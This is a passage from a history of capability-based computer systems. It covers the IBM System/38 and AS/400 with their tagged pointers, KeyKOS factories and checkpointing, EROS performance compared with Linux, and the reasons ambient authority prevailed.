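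The capability version of the i960 lasted longer in military aircraft. In 1989 the US military chose it as one of two standard 32-bit architectures for avionics, along with MIPS, a conventional RISC design. Each F-22 fighter contained 35 i960 MX processors, a faster capability version that Intel sold for thousands of dollars each. But the Air Force cut its order from 750 planes to 187, and Intel had stopped making the chip before the F-22's first flight in 1997. The military once had to pay Intel $22 million to restart production. Intel left the military business in 1998, and three years later the Air Force began moving the F-22 to PowerPC, a conventional processor.

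## IBM System/38 and AS/400: the capability machine that sold, 1978 to today

IBM announced the System/38, a capability computer for ordinary businesses, in 1978, three years before Intel released the 432. It delivered the first machines in 1980. The designers at IBM's laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, reused ideas from Future System, an earlier IBM project. In 1988 IBM replaced the System/38 with the AS/400, which sold much better. The line survives as the operating system IBM i, whose version 7.6 appeared in April 2025.

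The System/38 and AS/400 line is the main counterexample to the claim that capability machines could not succeed commercially, though a qualified one, because IBM later removed access rights from the pointers that customers' programs use.

### What customers bought

The System/38 was for companies that kept orders, payrolls and stock records. At first, programmers could use only the business languages COBOL and RPG III. IBM (1978) promoted the system's menus, help keys and single control language, and wanted customers to be able to convert easily from older systems.

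The System/38's database was part of the machine. One file could have several indexes, and the machine updated them all whenever the file changed (Dahlby, Henry and colleagues, 1978, *The IBM System/38*). So a warehouse could list orders by product while the accounts department listed the same orders by customer.

Everything in the System/38 was an object of one of 14 built-in types, including programs, message queues and collections of records. The operating system built each database file from four kinds of object, but the customer saw only a single file. Programs could use most objects only through instructions specific to their type and could not see how the machine stored them. According to Levy, the operating system and its related products took about 900,000 lines of code, supported by another 400,000 lines of microcode.

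IBM sold a finished business system whose customers rarely had to think about capabilities, whereas Intel sold a processor and left its customers to find or write most of the software. IBM's sales show that capability hardware did not stop a good product from selling, but they are weak evidence that anyone wanted capabilities for their own sake.

### Pointers among the data

IBM called its capabilities pointers. Each was 16 bytes long and could be stored anywhere among ordinary data. Each 40-bit word of memory had 32 bits that programs could access, seven bits for correcting memory errors, and one tag bit. A pointer was valid only if the tag bits in all four of its words were set.

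Every pointer also had to begin at a multiple of 16 bytes, because two adjacent pointers contain other runs of four tagged words. Here pointer A is at address 1600 and pointer B at 1616:

| Address | 1600 | 1604 | 1608 | 1612 | 1616 | 1620 | 1624 | 1628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| **Tag** | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |

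Without that rule, a program could have used A3, A4, B1 and B2 as a pointer that the machine never created, perhaps to an object the program had no right to use. The System/38 rejected that pointer because 1608 is not a multiple of 16. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* notes that a second tag bit, marking the first word of each pointer, would have made the rule unnecessary.

### One store for everything

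The System/38 had no separate file system. Every object had an address in a single 64-bit address space, whether it was in main memory or on disk. Programs used all objects as if they were in memory, and the machine moved 512-byte pages between memory and disk as needed.

| Part of the address | Bits |
|---|---|
| Extension to the segment number | 16 |
| Segment number | 24 |
| Segment within a group | 8 |
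| Page within the segment | 7 |
| Byte within the page | 9 |

The first two parts make a 40-bit number that identifies a group of up to 256 segments, each of 64 kilobytes. There are about 1.1 trillion such numbers, so the system never had to reuse one. A machine that created 1,000 groups every second would take about 35 years to use them all.

The hardware handled only the lower 48 bits of an address. The machine kept the 16-bit extension in a header stored with the segment, and compared it with the extension in the pointer. Suppose the system deletes an object with segment number 500 and extension 0, then creates another with the same segment number and extension 1. A leftover pointer to the first object still contains extension 0, so the comparison fails. CAL-TSS had caught old capabilities in much the same way.

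A pointer had the same form on disk as in memory, so IBM avoided the conversions that System 250 needed. The system still had to save the tags, however. A page had room for at most 32 pointers, so 32 bits were enough to record where they were. IBM stored these bits in unused space in the first pointer on the page, and an 8-byte header on the disk recorded that pointer's location.

The single store complicated the common task of making sure that a change has reached the disk. A program that handles payments may need to do this before it confirms a payment, but a programmer who sees only memory has no way to ask for it. IBM's solution was to give each object a setting for how often the system backed it up.

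### Fabry's forecast

Much of this design matches what Fabry had recommended in 1974. He had worked on the Chicago machine, whose operating system frequently had to convert capabilities between a memory form and a disk form. He proposed giving each segment a number that the system would never reuse, and keeping that number in the capability both in memory and on disk. The hardware would find the segment through a hash table, which computes where to look from the number, and would remember recent results. The System/38 did all of this, although it looked up pages instead of whole segments.

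In the same paper, he predicted that tags would win in the long run. He saw three advantages in keeping capabilities apart from data, all of which better technology could make unnecessary: capabilities could be longer than data words, memory needed no extra bits, and the operating system could easily find capabilities when it had to change them. His own design already removed the last advantage, because it never required the operating system to change a capability.

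The System/38 was the only capability system in Levy's 1984 survey that relied on tags. Levy thought the cost of memory and the complexity of the hardware had probably discouraged other designers, but wrote that memory cost should no longer matter. He added that it might be too soon to judge. Some later hardware did use tags, as Fabry had favored. Intel switched to them in the i960, and CHERI uses them too.

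### Two kinds of pointer

Many System/38 pointers identified an object without specifying what the holder could do with it. IBM called these unauthorized pointers. Authorized pointers also contained access rights, so only they were capabilities in the full sense.

The rights for unauthorized pointers came from user profiles. A profile listed the objects a user owned and the other objects the user could access, with the kinds of access allowed. When a program used an unauthorized pointer, the machine first checked whether the object was open to everyone. If not, it checked the profile of the user running the program.

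Suppose Ann owns a file of salaries and wants Carl to read it during an audit. With an unauthorized pointer, this happens:

1. Ann uses `GRANT AUTHORITY` to add permission to read the file to Carl's profile.
2. Carl's program uses its pointer to the file. The machine finds the permission in his profile and allows the access.
3. After the audit, Ann uses `RETRACT AUTHORITY` to remove the permission.
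4. Carl's program tries the same pointer again. The machine no longer finds the permission, so it refuses.

Ann could instead create an authorized pointer with the right to read and give it to Carl. The machine would take the right from the pointer without checking his profile, which is faster. But Carl could save copies or give one to his colleague Dan, and all the pointers would work for as long as the file existed, even if Carl's profile lost the permission. To withdraw access without deleting the file, the system would have to find every copy, which lecture notes from the University of New South Wales call "virtually impossible" because it means scanning memory.

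| | Authorized pointer | Unauthorized pointer |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the rights are** | in the pointer | in the user's profile, or with the object if they apply to everyone |
| **If Carl gives Dan a copy** | Dan can read the file | Dan can read it only if he has permission of his own |
| **If Ann removes Carl's permission** | Carl can still read the file | Carl can no longer read it |

Unauthorized pointers are slower to use and make sharing harder. If Ann wants to share a structure of 50 linked segments with four colleagues, she has to grant 200 permissions, one per segment for each colleague. If the links were authorized pointers, she could give each colleague one pointer to the top of the structure.

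They also bring back ambient authority. A program that Carl ran normally had his profile's authority and could have the machine turn an object's name into a pointer, so it could reach whatever Carl could, whether or not its task required it.

Protected procedures on the System/38 had the same weakness as the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing records. A program's owner could let it "adopt" the owner's profile, so that it could use objects its caller could not. The program could normally still use the caller's profile too, which gave it the same combination of authority as the compiler. If it accepted an object's name from its caller, it could have overwritten an object that the caller had no authority to change.

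IBM chose speed in the early design of its own operating system. Berstis, Truxal and Ranweiler (1978) report in *Addressing and Authorization* that after the operating system checked a user's authority, it had the machine store the result in the pointer for future use. By Levy's account of authorized pointers, later changes to the user's profile would not have affected that pointer.

### What the AS/400 changed

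The AS/400 of 1988 succeeded both the System/38 and the System/36, a more conventional business computer, and IBM designed it to be compatible with both. IBM's *AS/400 Security and Auditing Considerations Release 2* (1990) describes a machine that still had a single store, user profiles, adopted authority and special hardware for checking pointers. IBM intended it for installations of three to several hundred users, and customers could turn the security system off.

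The first AS/400s still allowed authorized pointers, which carried access rights, but IBM withdrew them from customers' programs in Version 1 Release 3 of the operating system. Frank Soltis, one of the System/38's designers, explained why in a 1998 reply to John Carr, who posted it to a mailing list for AS/400 users. Soltis wrote that the System/38's pointers had been capabilities, with some bits reserved for authority, but that IBM had to take the rights out of pointers "for all user code" to obtain C2 security certification. He concluded that the AS/400 was "NOT a capability-based machine".

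C2, a US government security rating, required among other things that owners be able to control which individual users could access their data. Soltis did not say which requirement was the problem, but it was probably this one, because an authorized pointer kept working after the owner had withdrawn permission.

IBM's own code was exempt from the withdrawal. In 1998, Soltis wrote that the operating system still used pointers that contained rights. IBM i also separates that code from customers' programs. According to IBM's *Security level 40*, when a customer's program tries to call internal system programs directly or reach objects through unsupported interfaces, the system can record the attempt at security level 30 and also blocks it at levels 40 and 50.

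Customers' programs still use tagged pointers. IBM's *_RSLOBJ() and _RSLOBJ2()* documents two functions that take an object's name and return a 16-byte tagged pointer to it. The tag makes the pointer unforgeable, but the pointer carries no access rights, so the user's permissions decide what the program can do with it. For these programs, IBM i is therefore closer to an ordinary system with access control lists than to Dennis and Van Horn's design, in which a capability includes access rights.

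### New processors under old programs

In the 1990s IBM moved the AS/400 to PowerPC, a processor with a different instruction set. On most computers, this change would have required every customer's programs to be recompiled or rewritten. IBM avoided much of that work because of a decision the System/38's designers had made in the 1970s.

Compilers for the System/38 produced programs in an intermediate language, which an instruction called `CREATE PROGRAM` translated into the machine's internal code. The language had no registers and did not depend on the size of a memory address. It had only one instruction for adding numbers, and the translator used a separate description of each number to choose the kind of addition.

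To change processors, IBM had to write a new translator and use it to retranslate programs from their intermediate form. Levy had pointed out that the system did not need to keep that form after translation, and customers who no longer had it had to recompile from the source code.

The 128-bit pointers also helped, because they had plenty of room for larger addresses. The AS/400 that IBM described in 1990 used 48-bit addresses, and PowerPC uses 64-bit ones. Soltis wrote that customers' code would not have to change as addresses grew.

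PowerPC needed additions to handle tags. IBM has never published full details, but *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions*, by an independent writer, pieces them together from public sources. Older AS/400s used custom memory modules with room for the tags. The PowerPC machines use standard modules and encode the tags in the bits that correct memory errors, so tags take up no extra memory. Programs can check only whether a whole 16-byte block is tagged.

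Another addition checks that when a program calculates an address, it does not go past the end of a 16-megabyte block, the size of a full segment group on the System/38.

These additions alone do not make pointers unforgeable. One of the new instructions prepares the processor to store a tagged block, so anyone who could run their own machine code could turn any address into a valid pointer. IBM i prevents this by generating all machine code through its own translator. The translator does not let customers use that instruction on data of their choice, and it adds a tag check whenever a program loads a pointer. Safety therefore depends on a correct translator, and the tags mainly make its checks faster.

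The same servers can also run Linux and AIX, IBM's version of Unix. Neither uses the tags, and when tag mode is off, the processor behaves like any other PowerPC.

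## KeyKOS and EROS: speed was no longer the obstacle, 1975 to 2009

In 1975 Tymshare, the time-sharing company whose compiler overwrote its own billing records, began an operating system for standard mainframes in which a program could reach nothing without a capability. IBM, by contrast, built special hardware to protect its pointers, then removed the access rights from the ones its customers used. Tymshare called its system GNOSIS, for "Great New Operating System In the Sky", and a later owner renamed it KeyKOS.

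*The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, 1992) lists Tymshare's three main requirements: more accurate accounting than any system then offered, 24-hour service, and enough security for customers who distrusted one another to share a machine. Tymshare could not isolate these customers completely, because they also wanted to share data and sell each other the use of programs.

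The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984, and a new company, Key Logic, took over the system the next year. By then it was already in commercial use. The developers date its first production work to January 1983, on an IBM 4341. *KeyKOS Documentation* (2001), from Agorics, a later licensee, gives 1981 and says the system processed credit card transactions.

### Pages, nodes and domains

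KeyKOS has two kinds of storage. A page holds 4,096 bytes of code or data, and a node has 16 slots that hold one capability each. The kernel never converts one into the other, so a program can't write bytes into a page and then use them as a capability. KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys, so a capability for a page is a "page key".

A program's address space is a tree of nodes with pages at the ends of the branches. Suppose a small program has one node. Slot 0 holds a read-only capability for a page of code, and slot 3 holds a capability to read and write a page of data. Address 13,000 is at byte 712 of the page in slot 3, so the program can change that byte. If it tries to write to address 100, in the code page, the kernel stops it and sends a message to a program called a keeper, which decides what to do. The same kind of tree can store what other systems would call a file.

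In KeyKOS, a domain is a process together with its protection domain. It consists of three nodes. The first holds up to 16 capabilities that the program can use, referring to them by slot number, as in a C-list. The second holds the register contents. The third, which the program normally can't reach, holds the capabilities for its address space, its keeper and its supply of processor time.

Domains work together by sending messages. A message contains a number that usually identifies the request, up to 4,096 bytes of data, and four capabilities. To send a message, a program needs a start key for the receiving domain. The receiving domain chooses a byte to put in each start key it issues, so it can tell its clients apart, much as services on MIT's PDP-1 did.

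A program that calls a service also sends a resume key, which the kernel creates for the reply. The key only lets the service answer, and once the service has used it, the kernel erases every copy. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, by contrast, Ben's procedure got a capability for Ann's suspended process and could change its registers.

A new domain inherits no authority from the person who started it. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) lists what processes on other systems have that a domain lacks, including a terminal and access to its creator's directory. The user's command program holds the capability for that directory, and other programs get only what the user passes to them. KeyKOS therefore came much closer to least authority from the start than Dennis and Van Horn's design, which gave every computation its user's root directory.

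KeyKOS rationed storage and processor time in the same way. A department that had paid for a megabyte received a capability for a space bank with 256 pages. It could set up smaller banks beneath its own, each with its own limit, and could later reclaim every page and node it had bought. The kernel then replaced all capabilities for that storage with empty ones. Processor time came from meters, which formed a similar hierarchy. When a meter reached zero, the domains that depended on it stopped without losing information, and a program that controlled the meter could add more time. Every use of the processor counted against the meters above it, so Tymshare could tell exactly whom to charge.

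### Running a secret program on secret data

Suppose Ben has written a program that estimates how much oil a field contains, and Ann has survey data for a field she may buy. Ben wants to charge people to use his program without letting them copy it. Ann wants an estimate, but fears the program will send her data to Ben or a competitor.

Hydra dealt with this by removing rights from a program's capabilities on each confined call. KeyKOS instead inspects the capabilities before the program starts. The mechanism is the factory, which Hardy patented. Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, and Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues (1986), in *Security in KeyKOS*, describe the procedure:

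1. Ben creates a factory and installs his program in it, along with capabilities for anything else the program needs.
2. He seals the factory. He can no longer change its contents, and he keeps only a requestor key, which lets its holder ask the factory for a new domain running the program. He gives Ann a copy.
3. Ann passes the requestor key to a factory of her own, which checks the capabilities in Ben's factory. It tells her whether they are safe but doesn't give them to her.
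4. If they are safe, Ann uses the requestor key and supplies storage from her space bank. Ben's factory builds a new domain there and gives her a capability to call it.
5. She sends the survey data to the new domain and receives the estimate.

The check in step 3 looks for "holes", meaning capabilities through which the program could affect something outside. Here is how it would treat four capabilities that Ben might install:

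| Capability in Ben's factory | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to his code | safe | The program cannot write there |
| A sense key for his table of rock types | safe | The program can read the table but not change it |
| Ben's space bank | hole | The program could buy storage that Ben controls and copy the data into it |
| A start key for Ben's logging program | hole | The program could send the data in a message |

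A sense key gives read-only access to a structure made of several nodes. If Ben's table is a tree, a capability that only reads the top node is still too powerful, because the program could use it to fetch a stronger capability for a lower node and write there. A sense key weakens the capabilities fetched through it. Those for nodes are returned as sense keys, those for pages are returned as read-only, and most others are returned empty. The program can therefore read the whole table but cannot leave a message in it.

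Ann can also choose to accept particular holes. If Ben charges for each estimate, she might allow a capability for a billing program that she trusts not to pass on her data. The factory then guarantees that Ben's program has no other way to send data out.

Ben's secret is safe because a capability to call a domain does not let its holder look inside. Examining or changing the new domain requires consent from both of them. But Ben depends on Ann's space bank to issue each node only once. If the bank gave Ann a second capability for one of the new domain's nodes, she could use it to reach his code. The software that creates factories, the space banks and several other services therefore had to be as trustworthy as the kernel. In 1986, Rajunas and colleagues counted 25,000 lines of such code, and another 25,000 lines of assembly language in the kernel.

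Some covert channels remained. For example, a program could time its access to a shared page to infer whether another program had used it recently. Rajunas and colleagues argued that other users' activity would obscure such signals, and that giving programs a simulated clock would remove the channels. IBM had tried such a clock experimentally but did not sell it.

They also acknowledged a limit to revocation. KeyKOS could revoke access with the usual intermediary, but two programs that can exchange capabilities through it may set up a direct connection that outlasts it. To be sure of cutting the programs off from each other, an owner must prevent or supervise such exchanges.

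### Surviving a power failure

The Berkeley team could not save CAL-TSS's C-lists on disk, and Plessey had to convert capabilities whenever they moved there. KeyKOS treated memory as a temporary copy of the disk, and its kernel kept no information that it could not rebuild from pages and nodes. Those pages and nodes included the registers and capabilities of every running program, so the kernel could save the entire system at once. It did so every few minutes:

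1. The kernel suspends all programs, for less than a second, while it finds the pages in memory that have changed.
2. It lets the programs continue and writes the changed pages to one of two checkpoint areas on the disk.
3. When it has finished writing, the new checkpoint becomes the one the system would restart from.
4. The kernel gradually copies the pages to their permanent places, and uses the other checkpoint area next time.

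Suppose a program is moving $50 between two accounts stored on different pages, and the kernel takes a checkpoint after the program has changed the first account but not the second. On a conventional system, a power failure could leave the money missing, with no program running to finish the transfer. KeyKOS restores the program as well as the pages, so the program goes on to change the second account.

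At a trade show in 1990, Key Logic let visitors ask to have a KeyKOS machine unplugged. It was running again within 30 seconds of power returning, with the same windows on the screen. Bomberger and colleagues report that several IBM 4341s ran for more than three years, through power failures, without a logical interruption. They say that users typically lost only a few seconds of typing, but a failure just before a checkpoint could erase a few minutes' work. Agorics puts the time spent on checkpoints at under 1 percent.

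This whole-system persistence also removes one reason for ambient authority. After a restart, a KeyKOS program resumes with its capabilities still in their slots, whereas a program on an ordinary computer has to find its files again by name, using the authority of the user who runs it.

### Card payments at 18 a second

A bank cannot lose even a few minutes of confirmed payments. The kernel therefore had an operation that saved one page immediately, and in 1986 William Frantz of Key Logic used it to build a transaction system called KeyTXF. KeyTXF wrote a transaction's changes to a log, saved the log to disk, and then updated the database. If the machine failed, KeyTXF repeated any logged changes that were not in the last checkpoint.

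Each running copy of an application called its own intermediary, which held a capability for the database that the application itself did not have. KeyTXF identified the transaction a request belonged to by the intermediary it came through, while other systems attached an identification number to every transaction.

On a standard benchmark, KeyTXF processed 18 transactions per second on an IBM 4341, as Frantz and Landau (1993), in *Object Oriented Transaction Processing in the KeyKOS Microkernel*, report. They adjusted for processor speed by dividing by the millions of instructions each machine could execute per second (MIPS):

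| System | Transactions per second per MIPS |
|---|---|
| KeyTXF | 13 |
| Various other systems | 0.7 to 7 |
| IBM's TPF | about 22 |

TPF, which airlines used for reservations, ran every application with full control of the machine, so it offered no protection at all.

The comparison comes from KeyKOS's own developers, who took the other systems' results from published industry figures. It also reflects KeyTXF's disk use more than its use of capabilities, because KeyTXF kept much of its data in memory and often saved several transactions with a single disk write. Still, it used several protected processes for each transaction, a design that Frantz and Landau say would have been too slow on a kernel without fast switching between processes. A bank wrote a program on KeyTXF to authorise credit card payments with about half the effort it would have expected on a conventional system, although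 nobody measured this formally.

Passing a message and switching domains took few instructions. Rajunas and colleagues give about 200 on IBM's System/370, and the 1992 paper gives 90. The 4341 executed about 1.3 million instructions per second, so a call and its reply would have taken very roughly 0.14 to 0.31 milliseconds. CAP took 0.24 milliseconds for the same job, with hardware and microcode designed for it.

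### Unix in six months

Key Logic also had to run the programs its customers already owned. A program written for another operating system makes requests that the KeyKOS kernel does not recognise. The kernel treats each one as an exception and sends it to the domain's keeper, along with the program's registers and a resume key. The keeper does what the other operating system would have done, then resumes the program. Developers used this method to run software for IBM's VM/370, part of its MVS, and two smaller IBM systems.

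The Unix version, KeyNIX, took one developer six months in 1990. He had no Unix source code but could draw on an earlier port of Minix, a small Unix-like system. KeyNIX had about 16,000 lines of code and ran compilers, command shells and the X window system from copies of existing program files. It had no networking and supported only the system calls that such programs needed. Programs built for Mach, the system that came with the same workstation, had to be relinked with a few new library routines.

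Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with Mach 2.5 on that workstation:

| Test | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process's number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Create a process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Replace a process's program | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Enlarge and shrink memory | 2,564 per second | 181 per second |
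| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

The authors called this a limited comparison and judged overall performance similar. KeyNIX's worst result came from an experiment in which the developer gave every file its own domain to manage its records. Opening a file then required four extra domain switches for each step of the directory search. The authors preferred to fix this by putting all the directory and file records in a single domain. Hydra's users had merged domains for the same reason, so fast switching had reduced the need to merge domains but had not removed it.

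Unix programs running under KeyNIX gained little from the capabilities underneath. Each process had its own keeper, so a crash in the Unix code would normally affect only that process. But every keeper held a capability for the root of the whole Unix file system and looked up whatever file name the program gave it, so a card game could presumably still have searched the player's e-mail.

### EROS and the ordinary page table

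Key Logic failed in 1991, in circumstances that made KeyKOS impractical to license, but interest in small kernels was growing. The April 1992 workshop where the KeyKOS paper was presented drew 334 people, more than three times the number expected, according to Langston (1992), in *Report on the Workshop on Micro-kernels and Other Kernel Architectures*. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the KeyKOS paper and later *Capability Myths Demolished*, had begun in 1991 to rebuild KeyKOS from its published documentation for the Intel processors used in personal computers. The new system, EROS (the Extremely Reliable Operating System), became his doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania.

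EROS kept KeyKOS's pages, nodes, space banks and checkpoints, and renamed the factory the constructor. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) reports that the code that ran with full control of the processor came to less than 64 kilobytes.

An EROS capability filled four 32-bit words and contained a type, an object identifier and a version number. The version number let the system detect old capabilities for storage it had since reused, as unique names had in CAL-TSS. Following such capabilities through a tree of nodes on every memory access would have made EROS far too slow. CAP avoided similar work with its capability unit, while EROS used the page table, which ordinary processors already consult to find where each page is in memory and whether the program may write to it.

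Suppose that the small program described earlier reads address 13,000 for the first time:

1. The processor finds no entry for that page in the page table, so it interrupts the program and calls the kernel.
2. The kernel starts from the capability for the program's address space, and follows slot 3 of the node to the capability for the page.
3. It brings the page into memory if necessary, then writes the page's location and the permitted access into the page table.
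4. The program tries again and succeeds. The processor can check later accesses to the page by itself, at the same speed as on any other operating system.

The page table is now a second copy of what the capabilities permit, so the kernel must keep the two consistent. If someone removes the capability from slot 3, the kernel must also cancel the page table entry it made from that capability, or the program could keep using the page.

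EROS handled processes similarly. It stored their permanent state in nodes, but the kernel copied active processes into a table arranged to suit the processor. Most messages could then pass between processes without the kernel reading the nodes. The kernel wrote the state back to the nodes when it took a checkpoint or needed the space in the table.

These methods protected memory more coarsely than the older capability machines had, which was part of the reason EROS was fast. System 250 could stop a program that tried to access word 45 of a 40-word call record. A page table protects 4,096 bytes at a time, so EROS would leave the same mistake for the programmer to find unless the access fell in a page the program could not use.

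### EROS against Linux

In slides for a December 1999 conference, Shapiro, Smith and Farber compared EROS with Linux 2.2.5 on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 192 megabytes of memory. Smaller numbers are better.

| Operation | EROS | Linux | Linux's time divided by EROS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in sending through a pipe | 5.66 µs | 8.34 µs | 1.5 |
| Send a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.56 s | 3.85 s | 1.1 |
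| Create a process | 0.664 ms | 1.92 ms | 2.9 |
| Switch between processes | 1.19 µs | 1.26 µs | 1.1 |
| Add memory to a program | 20.42 µs | 31.74 µs | 1.6 |
| Handle a page fault | 3.67 µs | 67 µs | 18 |
| Make a trivial system call | 1.6 µs | 0.7 µs | 0.4 |

The Linux page-fault time is from an older version, 2.0.34, because a temporary bug had slowed page faults in version 2.2. EROS was slower than Linux only on the trivial system call, probably because even the simplest request to its kernel goes through a capability.

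Each test times one small operation, so the results do not show how quickly either system would run a database, compile a large program or serve web pages. EROS also had far less existing software for testing such tasks. The operations were only roughly equivalent, since the two systems divide their work differently. Larry McVoy, who co-wrote lmbench, the test suite on which Shapiro's group modelled its own, objected more strongly. In a mailing list post, McVoy (2022), *Benchmarks*, he accused Shapiro of imitating the tests to get around lmbench's reporting rules and said the paper should never have been published. If he is right, the seven results may be a favourable selection, although EROS lost one of them.

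EROS compared less well with L4, a small kernel famous for fast messages. It took 640 processor cycles to pass a message, about 40 percent more than L4's 454. Shapiro and colleagues attributed some of the differences between the two designs to security. For example, L4 addressed a message to a numbered thread, whereas EROS required the sender to hold a capability for the recipient.

A call and its reply take 1,280 cycles, 640 each way. To limit switching to a tenth of the running time, each call must do about 11,500 cycles of work, or 29 microseconds on the Pentium II. A square root is still too little work to justify a call, but a directory lookup or a record update is enough.

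By 1999 an ordinary processor could run a capability system about as fast as Linux, at least on these basic operations and with memory protected by the page. Shapiro's group did not need the hardware that Lampson and Sturgis had thought essential. Slowness is still a good explanation for what happened to Hydra and the 432, but it can't explain why EROS found no users. It is also a weak explanation for KeyKOS, which did well on transaction benchmarks in 1986.

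### What Linux developers said in 1999

In June 1999 Eric Raymond, a prominent advocate of open-source software, recommended EROS to the Linux kernel mailing list. Raymond (1999) predicted that whatever followed Unix would probably resemble EROS. The replies were less enthusiastic, but most of the objections were not about speed.

In *Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, the Linux developer Ted Ts'o, posting as tytso (1999), thought that capabilities would end any hope of compatibility with POSIX, the standard for Unix programs. The calls that open, delete and rename files and accept network connections would each need a new argument, the capability authorising the operation. He saw a real benefit in this, because a program could no longer use an administrator's powers by accident. In the same discussion, Alan Cox (1999), another leading Linux developer, said he did not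 consider EROS a bad concept but had questions about how well it worked.

KeyNIX had already shown that a capability system could run Unix programs without changing those calls. But the keeper supplied the missing authority, which brought back the problem that capabilities were meant to solve. As Ts'o said, developers would have had to rewrite their programs to benefit from EROS. Shapiro and colleagues ranked performance last among their five priorities and included "Compatibility and (r)evolution" in their closing list of open questions.

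### CapROS and Coyotos

EROS never went into everyday use. Shapiro moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2000, where his group received military research funding to build secure services on the kernel. They wrote a window system, network software and the beginnings of a web browser.

In 2003 Shapiro published security problems in the way EROS passed messages. The kernel handed each message directly from sender to receiver without storing it, so each program depended on the other to be ready, even when neither trusted the other. L4 and every other kernel with this kind of messaging had the same weakness. His group stopped work on EROS and started a successor, Coyotos, with a new message design. They also hoped to prove mathematically that its kernel kept programs isolated.

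EROS continued from 2005 as CapROS, an open-source project with commercial aims. In April 2009 Shapiro told the Coyotos mailing list that active work had stopped several months earlier and was unlikely to resume. KeyKOS is among the ancestors of seL4, a later kernel that found commercial users.

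## Why ambient authority won: the explanations tested

While some engineers were building capability systems, others were writing the software that most computers came to run. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began Unix at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1969 and had rewritten most of it in Ritchie's new language, C, by 1973. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T from selling computer products, so it licensed Unix, with its source code, to universities for a small fee. Moving Unix to a new kind of computer required a C compiler and a fairly small amount of machine-specific code. By the 1980s, a company designing a workstation could therefore start with a working operating system and hire programmers who already knew it.

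C spread along with Unix, and much C code depended on conventional memory. A C program can treat an address as a number, do arithmetic on it, and use the result as an address again. Capability hardware blocks this because otherwise a program could forge a reference from any number. Moving to such hardware could therefore mean changing the programs as well as the operating system.

The personal computer brought far more people into computing. When IBM released its PC in 1981, Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system, MS-DOS, to other manufacturers, and companies such as Compaq were soon selling machines that ran the same programs. MS-DOS had no protection, so any program could change any file. Intel's 386 of 1985 could protect memory but still ran programs written for the 8086. Microsoft added access control lists in Windows NT in 1993, but most home users got them only with Windows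 XP in 2001. By then a huge number of programs relied on being able to open any of the user's files by name.

Each new program made an established system harder to leave. Suppose an office depends on 20 programs, and a rival system has a good equivalent for 90 percent of all programs. If each program's chance is independent, the probability that the rival has equivalents for all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Even at 99 percent coverage, the probability is only about 82 percent. Developers also prefer to write for the system with the most users, which widens the gap.

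This explains how a leading system stays ahead, but not why the leaders relied on ambient authority. The IBM PC did not exist in 1975, and Unix was still a small system used mainly in laboratories and universities.

### Speed

The most common explanation is that capabilities made computers too slow, and CAL-TSS, Hydra and the 432 were slow. Karger (1988), in *Improving Security and Performance for Capability Systems*, blames the early software systems' trouble mainly on their computers, which either had no hardware for translating addresses or gave programs too small an address space. He also criticises creating a protection domain for every subroutine, as the 432 did. He would create domains only where security required them, and rely on compilers to keep other routines from interfering with each other. A capability system would then need little hardware support beyond fast switching between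 domains.

Karger's remedy gives up some of the protection that Hydra's designers hoped for. But KeyKOS and EROS failed to spread even though both switched domains quickly on standard processors and EROS roughly matched Linux on basic operations.

Capability systems kept their reputation for slowness after the problem had passed. In 1988, five years after KeyKOS began production work, Karger still listed poor performance as one of their two main limitations. A buyer or research manager could have rejected capabilities as slow without testing a recent system.

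### Existing software

Another explanation is that buyers would have had to give up the programs they already owned. This was true of the 432, but CAL-TSS ran many programs written for Scope, KeyKOS ran Unix programs, and BiiN's operating system was compatible with Unix.

A first version of this compatibility could take little work, as the Scope simulator and KeyNIX showed. Karger worried more about keeping it up to date. Several projects had tried to run an emulated Unix on a small secure kernel, and he concluded that an emulator was as large a job as the operating system it imitated and had to change whenever the original did. KeyNIX suggests that he overestimated the initial work, although it supported only part of Unix. His point about later changes is harder to dispute, because Unix and Windows kept growing and their owners had no reason to wait for an imitator.

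KeyNIX also showed a more basic limit of compatibility, because unchanged programs kept their ambient authority. Karger proposed a partial solution, in which rules in the command interpreter limited the names a program could use. For the full benefit, developers would have to rewrite their programs, but the benefit would go to users of a system that few people yet had.

The claim is therefore only partly right, because old programs could run but could not gain much protection without being changed.

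### Demand for security

Perhaps buyers did not want what capabilities offered, although the designers had expected them to. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) described a future "computer utility" that would serve the public as telephone and electricity companies did. Its users would sell and rent programs and data to each other without mutual trust, so they would need protection that could change as their trust changed. Tymshare's customers already wanted something like this.

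The personal computer removed much of that market. People with their own machines no longer shared one with strangers, and they got most of their programs from a shop or a colleague. Ambient authority did less harm on a computer with one user and no network connection.

The main threats of the time also gave buyers little reason to care about capabilities. Karger wrote in 1988 that the largest losses came from insiders who misused access their jobs gave them. Outsiders mostly got in by guessing passwords or asking for files, because existing controls were so weak. Almost none of the published computer crimes involved breaking the operating system itself. Capabilities would have been most useful against Trojan horses, programs that secretly misuse the access of the person who runs them. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks in the early 1970s, but Karger reported that real ones had become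 common only recently, and that a virus had just turned up in a commercial software package.

#### The Orange Book

The US government tried to create a market for secure systems. In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for rating commercial products, known as the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives its history. Lipner had reviewed the criteria and had also supervised security work at Digital Equipment, which made the VAX.

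| Class | Name | Evaluations completed, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Verified design | 4 |
| B3 | Security domains | 5 |
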